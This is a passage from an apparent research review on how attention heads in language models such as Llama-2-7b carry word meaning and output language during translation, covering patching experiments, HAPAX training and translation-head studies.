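2. They run the base prompt and, at its final quotation mark, replace the outputs of the same 80 heads with the saved ones. The other 944 heads and all the MLPs work as usual.
3. The model writes a token. They intervene again at the new last position, and so on until the model has written ten tokens.
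4. They check the text against a list of accepted Chinese words for "child".

On their project page, Feucht and colleagues give the result as 孩子, the Chinese for "child".

Within one layer, the patch changes the state at the quotation mark by

$$\Delta x = \sum_{h} \left( o_h^{\text{source}} - o_h^{\text{base}} \right),$$

where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and the sum covers the patched heads in that layer. The patch therefore adds what these heads retrieved for "niño" and takes away what they had retrieved for レモン. Without the repetition in step 3, the heads would read the base prompt again after the first token and could bring the lemon back.

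Copying tokens can't explain this answer. Neither "niño" nor "bambino" shares a character with 孩子, so the heads couldn't have copied its tokens from the source word or its translation. The patch also can't have moved only a pointer to the word that needs translating. Both prompts have that word in the same place, so a pointer would have made the model translate レモン.

When Dumas and colleagues patched the whole state at the final quotation mark, they transferred the language, Italian, along with the word. They therefore never obtained this kind of answer by patching there. Patching only the outputs of chosen heads separates the language from the word, even though both end up in the same vector.

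The heads may still carry something close to the English word "child", which the model then expresses in Chinese. Feucht and colleagues expect the representations to lean towards English because the models they studied learned mostly from English text. The test with "tie" and its two German equivalents would also work here, with the head outputs in place of the hidden state.

The lenient scoring rule that would accept "train" for "rain" can also accept wrong words in Chinese, because many short words occur inside longer ones. For the source word "water" (水), the rule would accept 水果, which means "fruit". Checking ten tokens is still better than checking one, especially for characters that the tokenizer splits into bytes.

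### Why the effect peaks near 80 heads

Feucht and colleagues tried patching with three language sets in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b: Spanish-Italian into Japanese-Chinese, French-English into German-Russian, and Russian-Spanish into English-Japanese. They varied the number of patched heads, $k$. In the Spanish-Italian example, the effect in Llama-2-7b was strongest at about $k = 80$.

If the patch worked at all, the curve for the Chinese word for "child" had to peak at some intermediate $k$, because that word is the wrong answer at both ends. With $k = 0$, the experimenters change nothing and the model writes the Chinese for "lemon". With $k = 1{,}024$, they replace the output of every head at the final quotation mark. Both prompts have the same token there, and the MLPs depend only on the state at their own position, so that state would become identical to the one in the source run and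 the model would begin to write "bambino".

The position of the peak, at around 80 heads, is more informative. A patch of that size includes enough of the word to change the answer but not enough of the other information to change the language. When Feucht and colleagues disabled heads on the vocabulary lists, translation and nonsense copying also separated most clearly at around 80 heads. Those lists use a different layout, and the task is always to translate into English, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one kind of prompt.

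### How function vector heads represent a task

The output language has to come from somewhere else in the base run. Function vector heads are the obvious candidates. Todd and colleagues introduced them in 2024. Their method, as *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes it, starts by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task $t$:

$$\bar a_t^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a^{(l,h)}(p).$$

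The experimenter then takes corrupted prompts, whose examples no longer demonstrate the task properly, and patches in this average for one head at a time. Heads that raise the probability of the right answer most, on average, form a set $A$. The function vector for the task is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \bar a_t^{(l,h)}.$$

Averaging makes this a test for the task. Averaging a head's output over prompts that ask for the translations of thousands of different words removes most of the information about any one word but keeps the instruction the prompts share. The corrupted prompt still contains the word to translate, so a head can help by supplying the missing instruction, even though its average output doesn't identify the word.

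Function vector heads also matter for tasks other than translation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with ordinary induction heads in 12 models and found that models, especially larger ones, rely mainly on function vector heads to learn a task from a few examples. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the token-copying heads matter less because most such tasks don't require verbatim copying.

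A head can influence a task even if it represents that task differently from prompt to prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) moved head outputs between prompts in different formats, such as an open-ended question and a multiple-choice question about the same relation. Patching across formats still identified some of the original function vector heads, although these heads represent the task differently in each format. It did not identify a second group of heads whose representations change less with the format. (The study calls these "concept vector" heads, but "concept" here means a relation such as "antonym of", not the meaning of a word.) A head with a stable representation therefore may not drive the answer, which is a good reason to test heads by patching as well as by comparing their outputs.

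### Changing the language and keeping the word

Feucht and colleagues repeated their patching experiment with the top function vector heads instead of the top concept heads. This time they checked whether the model output the base word in the source prompt's output language. Suppose the source prompt translates the French "enfant" into English, and the base prompt translates the German "Zitrone" into Russian. If the heads carry only the output language, the model should write "lemon" instead of "лимон".

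Patching head outputs from French-English prompts into German-Russian ones changed the output language to English but kept the base prompt's concept. The head outputs came from individual source prompts, not from an average, so the patch could also have carried over the source word "enfant". The model kept the base word, which is evidence that these heads contribute much less to the choice of word than to the choice of language. The plot for Llama-2-7b covers 128 prompts, so the standard error of any success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points.

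However, the same procedure failed with Spanish-Italian prompts patched into Japanese-Chinese ones, where the output did not change to Italian.

| Source prompt | Base prompt | After moving concept heads | After moving function vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to Italian | Japanese to Chinese | Source word in Chinese | No switch to Italian |
| French to English | German to Russian | Source word in Russian, with the weakest effect of the three sets | Base word in English |
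| Russian to Spanish | English to Japanese | Source word in Japanese | – |

Despite this failure, the answer position must contain some movable information about Italian. When Dumas and colleagues moved the whole state from a German-Italian prompt into a French-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b wrote "limone". The input languages differed from those in the failed experiment, but the output languages were the same two, Italian and Chinese. Something besides the top function vector heads must therefore help specify Italian, perhaps lower-ranked heads or MLPs that use information the patch left out.

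English may also be a special case, because Llama-2 was trained mostly on English and could default to it when information about the output language is missing. The patch from French-English removes whatever the heads had contributed about Russian, and that loss alone might be enough to produce "lemon". This default would not explain an Italian output after a patch from Spanish-Italian.

Replacing the heads' outputs in the German-Russian prompt with their averages over unrelated text would test this. If the model still wrote "lemon", the English source prompt would have contributed nothing. Patching from Spanish-Italian into German-Russian would also help, since the two reported sets differ in both the source language and the language the patch has to displace.

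Feucht and colleagues point out that, in the table, concept patching works least well in the language set where function vector patching works best. They illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of head with a single example, but no language set shows both effects at full strength. One possible reason is that the concept heads also carry some information about the output language. If the information about English is strong enough to override Russian, the patched model would write "child" in English, lowering the score for the Russian word. Information about Italian might be too weak to interfere with Chinese. Counting how often each concept patch produced the source word in the source language would show whether this happens.

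Longer Russian words could also explain part of the difference, since the model has more chances to make a mistake before it completes an accepted answer. The patches into Chinese and Russian would be easier to compare if the expected answers had the same number of tokens.

### Removing either group stops translation

Without patching, it would be hard to tell concept heads from function vector heads. Feucht and colleagues repeated the vocabulary-list ablations, choosing heads by the function vector ranking, and found a large drop on the tasks that a model can't do by copying tokens. Translation fails much as it does when the concept heads are ablated. From these results alone, a researcher might reasonably label both groups "heads for word meaning".

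Both groups of heads can be necessary for different reasons. Let $w$ be the probability that the model retrieves the right word, and $t$ the probability that it follows the right instruction. If the two are independent, the model translates correctly with probability about $wt$. With invented values of 0.9 for each, the intact model succeeds 81% of the time, and reducing either one alone to 0.1 lowers this to 9%. We can't tell from accuracy alone which one fell, but we can tell by patching, because a change in the word and a change in the language lead to different answers.

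Feucht and colleagues attribute the drop after removing function vector heads mainly to the output language. As with the concept heads, the output language can't explain the losses on synonyms and antonyms. Their broader explanation, that a model can't perform a task without information about what the task is, covers all these cases.

The ablation also gives moderate reason to doubt that the model always falls back on English. English is the right output language on the vocabulary lists, so a model that defaults to English should have kept translating even without the function vector heads. However, the model may also have lost the instruction to translate and repeated the French word.

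### The head at the top of both rankings

Head 14.1 leads both rankings in Llama-2-7b, and one head also leads both in Llama-3-8b. Patching the top heads from either ranking therefore also moves the shared head's output.

Across all heads, the concept copying and function vector scores are positively correlated in all four models that Feucht and colleagues scored, but only weakly. The correlations are strongest in the Llama models, which have extreme outliers. One head can have a surprisingly large effect on such a figure. Suppose the two scores are unrelated for 1,023 heads, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one further head scores 20 on both. The correlation across all 1,024 heads is then approximately

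$$r \approx \frac{20^2}{1{,}023 + 20^2} \approx 0.28.$$

With so many heads, this correlation would be highly significant even if only one head produced it. A rank correlation limits the influence of extreme scores, so it would better show whether the other heads tend to have both roles.

The simplest explanation for the outlier, head 14.1, is that it writes two kinds of information. A high copying score suggests that the head carries information about a particular name, whereas the function vector score comes from an average that contains little about any one word. The head's output can vary in up to 128 dimensions, so there is enough room for both. Head 14.1 could instead have a large influence on whatever the model does, but the two scores measure quite different effects.

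The layer of head 14.1 fits a role in setting the output language. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, the state at the answer position specified the language from about layer 12 and began to include the word at about layer 16 or 17, so layer 14 falls between the two. The head can't be the only source of the language, since patching before layer 14 already changed the language, but it could strengthen information that was already there.

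A further experiment could try to separate the two parts of the head's output. For a source prompt with word $w$ and task $t$, write

$$o(w,t) = \bar o(t) + \big[o(w,t) - \bar o(t)\big],$$

where $\bar o(t)$ is the head's average output over many words in the same task. The average should contain the task, and the difference in brackets should contain the word. In the "niño" example, the experimenter would keep the head's average output for Japanese-Chinese prompts and add only the difference for "niño". If head 14.1 writes the word and the task separately, this patch should push the answer towards 孩子. Using the Spanish-Italian average with the difference for レモン should instead push it towards "limone". The effect of a single head might be too small to change the answer, so the experiment should measure probabilities, or treat the other shared heads in the same way.

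If these patches failed while the head's complete output worked, the word and the task would be harder to separate than the two rankings suggest. A quicker check would be to patch the top 80 concept heads without head 14.1. If the French-English patch then produced more Russian translations of the source word, the shared head had probably also been transferring English as the output language.

### A sharper split in a vision-language model

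*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found a much cleaner separation in a model that takes images as well as text. The model names a coloured shape in one of several languages. The experimenters patch groups of heads from a run with one shape and language into a run with another shape and language. One group is 32 "gaze heads", which the study had found with a different task involving letters, and another is 16 "language heads".

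| Heads moved | Shape changes, language stays | Language changes, shape stays |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 16 language heads | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| 32 random heads | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Patching random heads rules out the possibility that moving any 32 heads would work. After the gaze-head patch, the model still gave its original answer in 13.8% of cases, so in most failures the patch had no visible effect. When the source and base runs used the same language, the success rate was 86.8%. Using different languages therefore lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points, and most failures had some other cause. The same comparison for Llama would show how much of the difference between language sets comes from the languages themselves.

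The gaze heads' combined output also changed little with the language. The cosine similarity was 0.95 between outputs for the same image under two languages, and 0.50 between outputs for different images under the same language. This nearly matches Feucht and colleagues' prediction that concept heads should produce the same output for "waxwing" and its Russian equivalent. Successful patching shows only that the outputs are similar enough for later layers to use them in the same way.

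However, naming a shape is an easier case than translating a word. A picture contains no spelling for the heads to copy and no word in an input language, so the information they retrieve is less likely to depend on a language. The set of possible answers is also likely to be much smaller than a vocabulary of nouns. A separate search for the heads that matter most in the shape task found 32 that changed the shape in every case, so the gaze heads carry most of this information but not all.

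In the Llama models, the evidence that the concept heads carry meaning is stronger than the evidence that the function vector heads carry the output language. Moving the outputs of the concept heads changes the word across several language pairs, while moving those of the function vector heads changes the language only when the new language is English. The evidence supports two groups of heads with different main effects, but not a clean division between heads that carry words and heads that carry instructions, because head 14.1 is in both groups.

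## Evidence from training

Most of the experiments so far tested finished models. Disabling a head in a finished model can show that the model needs that head to translate, but not that the model learned to translate because the head formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about induction heads. Heads that retrieve meaning might have started out as heads that copy tokens, or the two kinds might have developed separately.

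In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads, which do the copying, formed abruptly and early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before then, the models relied on how common each token was and predicted no better when a sequence repeated. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might underlie much of what models learn from examples in a prompt, which would include translating a new word after five translated examples.

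### From token copier to concept copier

Feucht and colleagues calculated both copying scores at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept induction heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads, which suggests that concept heads might develop from token-copying heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia, the model whose ablation results didn't fit. Its training was shorter, perhaps too short for its heads to change roles.

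Such a change would be mechanically plausible because a token induction head can already find the place in the earlier text that matches the current one. To retrieve a whole word, it would have to shift its attention from "window" to "ane" and write more of the information there.

But a head can do one job before another without the first leading to the second. Şahin and colleagues found that some heads lean towards induction before any training. They took a model with random weights and replaced one layer's output with output from the same model after 5,000 training steps. The replacement output contained information about each position's previous token. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training. A head with this kind of early advantage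 might learn to copy tokens first simply because that is easier, and learn to copy words later.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the same order in a model's behaviour. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on nine languages, token copying developed first, alongside basic linguistic abilities. Mechanisms that could translate words with no shared tokens developed later. As these mechanisms developed, the model made fewer copying mistakes and copied more selectively. Researchers have to interfere with the first stage to find out whether the second depends on it.

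### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues first tried to interfere with induction heads directly. When they penalised the heads' usual attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset strong induction heads to random weights in a small model, the model developed about three times as many. They then changed what the model learns from, using a method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

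During ordinary training, a model predicts every token of a text and adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, which is high when it gave the correct token a low probability. HAPAX leaves out the loss wherever the current token and the next one have already appeared together in the same context window. The set of omitted, or masked, positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\},$$

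where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. The model still reads these tokens, but it learns nothing from predicting them.

Suppose a text contains "a waxwing sang" and later "the waxwing flew". In the second "waxwing", the token "w" counts towards the loss because it follows "the" instead of "a". The tokens "ax" and "wing" don't count because each follows the same token as before. The next token, "flew", does count. An induction head would promote "sang" there because "sang" followed "wing" the first time.

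HAPAX penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. At every position that counts toward the training loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the text, so copying what did follow it is always wrong. We should expect the model to learn to avoid copying, and there are signs that it did. Among the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the correct token less likely on repeated random text, compared with two in the ordinary model. Accuracy at repeating natural text also declined during training.

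The main comparison is between two one-billion-parameter models trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, with the same settings and starting weights. For HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues masked 13.2 billion of those tokens, or 31.7%. Losing that much of the training signal might weaken copying whichever tokens were masked, so they trained a third model with the same number of positions masked at random. They stopped it after 5,000 steps, about a quarter of the full run, and tested all three models at that point on a sequence of 25 random tokens that appears twice, leaving the last token for the model to predict.

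| Training | Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random positions masked | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

Masking positions at random made almost no difference, so the choice of positions must explain the drop. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model still scored about 94%, the HAPAX model got roughly three sequences in ten right. Its copying had recovered somewhat since step 5,000 but was still much weaker than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

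Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that masks a position if both tokens are merely similar to those in an earlier pair. It masked 52.5% of tokens and reduced repetition accuracy by 89%.

### Translation scores under HAPAX

If translation could develop only from strong copying, the HAPAX models should translate worse than the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues tested this on their five-example prompts, with 981 words from each of eight languages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the ordinary model.

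| Input language | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 11.0% | 11.9% | 14.5%* |
| Spanish | 7.0% | 11.7%* | 14.2%* |
| Italian | 4.8% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.7% | 8.1%* | 9.9%* |
| Chinese | 4.1% | 6.8%* | 10.1%* |
| Polish | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Indonesian | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.4% | 2.3%* | 3.8%* |
| **Average** | **4.3%** | **6.1%** | **7.9%** |

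The models that copy less translate slightly better. The stricter model's lead is surprising because it averaged only 10.9% across 34 tasks, including these eight, while the ordinary model averaged 20.6%.

Both averages, 4.3% and 6.1%, stayed the same when Şahin and colleagues excluded the correct answer from the five examples. On knowledge tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the same change lowered the ordinary model's score from 18.1% to 12.4%, so nearly a third of that score depended on having the answer in the prompt. Translation avoids this problem because few words share a translation, so it is a fairer way to compare a model that copies well with one that copies badly.

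A model could also gain from copying words that are spelled the same in both languages, and the description of the word lists mentions no filter for these. But such words should favour the ordinary model, so they can't explain why it does worse. The problem mostly doesn't arise in Chinese and Japanese, and the HAPAX model does better there too, with 67 correct words to 40 in Chinese and 23 to 4 in Japanese.

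Copying can't inflate these scores much, but it can lower them when a model repeats the input word or an earlier answer. HAPAX trains a model to avoid this kind of mistake, so the HAPAX model could score higher without being any better at retrieving meanings. It seems to avoid earlier answers, since its score on knowledge tasks rose from 18.8% to 21.4% when all the example answers were wrong. Counting how many of each model's mistakes repeat the input word or an earlier answer would show how much of the gap in translation scores comes from copying.

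The low scores are a more serious limitation. On average, the ordinary model translated about 42 of the 981 words correctly and the HAPAX model about 60. Since the ordinary model can barely translate, the absence of a drop is weak evidence about whether weaker copying would harm a good translator. The words that both models get right may also be mostly common, single-token words, for which concept heads seem to matter less. The confidence intervals account for variation between test words but not for how much the scores would vary if the same models were trained again.

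A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, gave a similar result. The ordinary model scored 9.6% on translation and the HAPAX model 13.3%, with significant differences in seven of the eight languages. In French, the scores were 19.2% and 25.1%. These models are still poor translators, but here the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a model can begin to translate without first becoming good at copying. They don't show that it could do so without any copying, or that it could learn to translate well.

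### Concept heads under HAPAX

A model that translates without strong copying may not be using concept induction heads. In an appendix, Şahin and colleagues calculated Feucht and colleagues' concept copying score for the heads of both models. The ranked scores followed a similar trend in the two models, so suppressing verbatim copying did not noticeably weaken concept copying. This is the most direct evidence that concept heads don't have to develop from strong token-copying heads.

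This result is slightly odd, because some of the HAPAX model's heads still find the name even though the scoring prompt relies on repeated random tokens, which the model is bad at continuing. Perhaps the heads don't need to match the preceding tokens, because a name stands out from random text.

The masking rule also leaves a training signal for concept heads. In the waxwing example, the second "w" still counts towards the loss. The fact that the text is about a waxwing helps to predict it, whereas matching on "the" doesn't, because any earlier "the" came before a different word. HAPAX therefore still rewards a model for predicting that an earlier word will return in a new context, which is close to what a concept head does.

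However, Şahin and colleagues report no experiment that disables the concept heads, so we know that the HAPAX model has these heads but not whether its few correct translations depend on them. They did disable function vector heads and found that these matter for tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

In the same appendix, disabling just the two strongest previous-token heads, which supply the records that induction heads match against, brought the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero. It did less damage in the HAPAX model and less still in the stricter version. Ordinary training may therefore make meaning retrieval share some of its early steps with copying, even if it can develop with less reliance on them.

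### Shared concepts during EuroLLM's training

EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained mainly on European languages, is a much better translator. Körner and colleagues studied 26 checkpoints spread over its four trillion training tokens. By the second checkpoint, the model consistently copied English words when English was both the source and target language in the prompt. At this stage, it tended to copy words even when it was supposed to translate them.

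At each checkpoint, they repeated the test that patches in a concept's average hidden state from several languages. The results suggest that language-specific representations don't come long before shared ones. If the model started with separate representations for each language and merged them gradually, the average should work badly at first, while a state from a prompt that only copies an English word should work well. For answers in English, the English state did work best early on, but the average was not far behind. For answers in Chinese or Russian, the average worked at least as well as the English state throughout.

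The patch changes the state at the word to be translated, so some heads must already have been carrying meaning from that word to the answer. Körner and colleagues did not look for these heads.

EuroLLM's first checkpoint may also come too late to capture any stage at which the model could copy but had no shared concepts. It comes after about 48 billion tokens, which is more than the smaller HAPAX models were trained on in total and about ten times as many as Olsson and colleagues' models had processed by the time their induction heads had formed.

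Scoring answers only as right or wrong could hide a representation that is still vague, so native speakers sorted the patched model's answers by type. They treated "dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor" and "arrow" for "archer" as partly right, and "sheep" for "aunt" as simply wrong. Partly right answers outnumbered wrong ones in every language setting. The averaged states seem to contain part of a concept's meaning before the model can produce the exact word. (The category is generous, since it also includes words left untranslated, such as "cultura" for "culture".)

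As with "pêche" and "coin", some of the gain from patching comes from removing an ambiguity or stopping the model from copying, so the gain at a given checkpoint is a poor measure of how far shared representations have developed. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching made translations worse, which suggests that the model had not yet formed good shared representations of those concepts.

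In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers added translations between many pairs of languages, whereas earlier translations had mostly involved English. Exact answers then became more common, while the share of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues credit the new translations, but the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

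They also ran the test on OLMo-2-7b, whose first checkpoint comes after only one billion tokens. Its training text is nearly all English, and the multi-language average worked clearly less well than the English state at first, then improved as training went on. Feucht and colleagues saw token copiers become concept copiers in the same model, but neither group compared the two timelines. If the average began to work only as those heads changed roles, that would support the idea that meaning retrieval grew out of copying in this model. If it worked before then, other heads must have been retrieving meanings first.

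## Evidence from whole-sentence translation

Feucht and colleagues ranked heads with a copying test, then tried them on single-word translation. Other groups started from translation and searched for the heads it depends on, at first with single words and later with whole sentences. These groups agree that a few heads matter far more than the rest, but they often disagree about which ones. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each group changed in its prompts.

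### Replacing the name of the language

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that Llama-2-7b needs to translate a single word. They took prompts that the model answered correctly and wrote corrupted versions, in which "Nothing", for example, replaces the name of the output language:

```
normal prompt:     English: "cloud" - 中文: "
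corrupted prompt:  English: "cloud" - Nothing: "
```

Zhang and colleagues replaced each head's output in the normal run with its output from the corrupted run, one head at a time, and measured how much the score of the correct word changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the score by more than 1%. Most of these heads are in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. When they disabled these heads one after another, English-Chinese accuracy fell sharply, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2%.

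However, "cloud" appears in both prompts. A head that retrieves CLOUD regardless of the instruction would write the same thing in both runs, so replacing its output would have no effect and the search would miss it. The search can find heads that supply the output language, and heads that retrieve the word only when the prompt asks for a translation.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the heads they found by what each head attends to. "Source heads" attend to the word to be translated, "indicator heads" to the language names and punctuation, and "positional heads" mostly to neighbouring tokens. A source head could be on the list because it attends less to "cloud" when the prompt contains "Nothing". But we can't tell from its attention whether it then writes the word's meaning, its spelling or something else.

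The ablation doesn't settle this either. Zhang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over corrupted prompts for many different words. That removes both the particular word and the instruction, so accuracy would fall whichever one the head had supplied.

The set of heads that matter for translation also changed noticeably after the model had trained on another billion tokens of general text, but fine-tuning on translations changed it very little. Fine-tuning only 64 heads improved translation about as much as fine-tuning the whole model. In the published version of the study, Zhang and colleagues report that the components they found also matter for translating sentences.

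### Corrupting the examples

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied whole sentences. They divide translation into two parts, writing in the right language and writing something that means the same as the source. Their prompts give five sentences with translations and then a sixth sentence to translate, without any instruction or language names. To separate the two parts, they corrupt the example answers in two ways. For translation from English into French, the prompts might look like this (the sentences are invented):

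| Prompt | Answer given for "The door is open" | What the examples no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | La porte est ouverte | – |
| Mixed languages | La puerta está abierta (Spanish, with other languages in other examples) | Which language to write |
| Random answers | Il pleut depuis lundi ("It has been raining since Monday") | That the answer should match the source |

The sentence to translate stays the same throughout. For each head $h$, Lasnier and colleagues average its output over many clean prompts, put this average $\bar a_h$ into the run on a corrupted prompt $\tilde c$, and measure the change in the log-probability of the correct next token $y$:

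$$\Delta_h = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde c,\ a_h \leftarrow \bar a_h\big) - \log p\big(y \mid \tilde c\big).$$

They call the heads that help most with mixed languages "language heads" and those that help most with random answers "translation heads".

A sentence has many tokens, so they also need to choose where to measure this. They give the model the correct translation up to each position $i$ and compare its next-token predictions under the clean prompt $c$ and the corrupted one. They patch where the two predictions differ most, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

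$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_v P(v \mid c, y_{<i})\, \log\frac{P(v \mid c, y_{<i})}{P(v \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})}.$$

For example, "The cat is sleeping" translates to "Le chat dort". If the corruption lowers the probability of "Le" at the start from 0.5 to 0.3, and that of "chat" after "Le" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergences are about 0.09 and 1.76, counting all other tokens as one alternative. The method would then choose the point where the model is about to write "chat".

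Measuring at the first token identified much the same top heads, although the position mattered more in smaller models.

The experiments covered models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama families, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each model was tested on translation from English into ten other languages and back, giving 20 directions. Most of the main results come from Gemma-3-12B. Only five to ten of its heads stood out in each direction, and they were largely the same heads across directions.

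Language heads and translation heads were mostly different, but they overlapped considerably more than they would by chance. For the top 5% of each, the Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.13. In a model with 1,000 heads, two lists of 50 would then have 11 or 12 heads in common, while two random lists would share only two or three.

### What an average can carry

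To check that the heads they had found were enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B a new sentence with no examples and no instruction. While the model wrote its answer, they added the average outputs of about 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads. The model then translated about as well as it did when the prompt told it to translate and named the languages. It translated poorly when they added only one group's outputs.

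The averages come from other sentences, so they can't supply the meaning of the new one. They make the model translate, and the rest of the model has to retrieve the content. In this respect the translation heads resemble function vector heads, whose average output signals a task.

The patching method favours such heads from the start. Suppose that a head's output is the sum of a task part $t$ and a part $s$ that depends on the sentence. Replacing its output in the corrupted run with the average $t_{\text{clean}} + \bar s$ changes it by

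$$(t_{\text{clean}} + \bar s) - (t_{\text{corrupt}} + s) = (t_{\text{clean}} - t_{\text{corrupt}}) - (s - \bar s).$$

The first bracket restores information about the task, and the second removes whatever the head had retrieved from this sentence. If a head carried only the meaning of "The cat is sleeping", the patch would add nothing useful and could remove useful information, so the head's score would be zero or negative. If the corrupted examples had stopped the head from retrieving that meaning, the patch would remove less, but the average still couldn't restore the meaning.

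The resulting list can still include heads that carry meaning, but only if they also carry the task. Head 14.1 in Llama-2-7b may be one of these. A high score, however, is evidence only that a head carries the task.

This also makes the small effect of token position less surprising, because the instruction to translate into French stays the same throughout the sentence while the word to retrieve changes at every step.

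Lasnier and colleagues found that the averages from translation heads hardly depend on the languages involved. For the strongest translation head, averages from different translation directions usually had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 with each other, but about 0 with the head's average over ordinary web text. Using averages from another direction barely changed translation quality, except in some cases involving Wolof, which the model writes badly. When they converted the averages in Gemma-3-4B to tokens, the strongest language head's average for French gave "French" and "Quebec". The strongest translation head gave an odd mixture of tokens in several scripts, including "Pérez", "Pokémon" and "impactful".

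These results suggest that the model has a shared signal for "write something equivalent", but they don't test whether it has a shared representation of what a particular sentence means.

They also compared their heads in Llama-2-7b with the ones Zhang and colleagues had found. Four of Zhang and colleagues' top five counted as language heads, as one would expect if the prompts differed mainly in the name of the output language. The eighth head in Zhang and colleagues' ranking, 15.9, was the third-strongest translation head, but the top one, 31.8, had almost no effect in the new test.

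Lasnier and colleagues do not name head 14.1, the top concept copier, in this comparison. (Head 14.10, one of the language heads, is different.) Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads of the same model, so anyone with all three full rankings could check whether concept induction heads appear further down the other two lists.

### When English is the output language

Lasnier and colleagues also set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and explicitly instructed the model to translate. When it translated from English, removing just 1% of the language heads left it unable to keep to the output language, and it switched between several languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads lowered quality more gradually. The model often repeated the source, and some of its attempts were bad translations.

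The pattern reversed when the model translated *into* English. It kept writing English without the language heads, and removing the translation heads did much more harm. Removing the same number of random heads had much less effect in either case. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is a strong default because of the models' training, and that the language heads have to override it.

These results make it more plausible that the switch from Russian to English that Feucht and colleagues reported was only a fallback to English. They don't confirm it, because Gemma without its language heads mixed several languages when it was supposed to write in a language other than English.

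The repeated source sentences suggest that the model has lost the instruction to translate. The bad translations are harder to explain this way, because a model that still attempts a translation presumably still has the instruction. Some translation heads may also carry words, or a weakened instruction may make the remaining heads retrieve words less reliably. Changing the source sentence while keeping the instruction the same would help decide between these explanations.

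### Changing the source sentence

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) make this change in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*. They propose that language models translate by converting a sentence into a shared set of internal features and then generating text in another language from those features. To find the heads involved, they use two prompts that have the same two examples and language names but different final sentences.

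They take a correct translation $r$ and calculate how much more likely it is after the right source sentence than after the wrong one:

$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the prompt with the sentence that $r$ translates, and $p_{\text{cf}}$ is the prompt with a different sentence. Each $\log \pi$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in $r$. For example, if "Le chat dort" has a log-probability of −3 after "The cat is sleeping" and −15 after "The train was late", then $M$ is 12. If replacing one head's output with its output from the train prompt lowers the −3 to −4, $M$ falls to 11, and the head's effect is 1.

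A head that carried only the instruction "translate into French" would write the same output in both runs, so it would have no effect. A head can therefore score high only if it carries information that depends on the source sentence, which averaging removes.

Running this for every head and sentence would take too long, so Brinton and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. The estimate for a head with output $z$ is

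$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(z) = \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{cf}}).$$

The gradient is the rate at which $M$ changes with the head's output. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant between the two outputs, which may not be true for heads with large effects.

They compare the results with three controls:

1. In the same-language control, the source and output languages are the same, so the correct answer is a copy of the source.
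2. In the null cross-language control, the output is in another language but translates neither of the two source sentences.
3. In the null same-language control, the output is in the source language but repeats neither sentence.

The first control helps to rule out heads that only copy. The other two show how much any change of source sentence disturbs the model, even when neither sentence matches the output. Across all heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the effect in translation was 3.0 times that in the null cross-language control, and for the top ten heads it was 5.2 times. The ratios in Aya-23-8B were 2.5 and 4.3, and the differences from the same-language controls were of similar size. Heads picked for their large effects in translation are likely to have a higher ratio, so the figures for all heads are probably the fairer summary.

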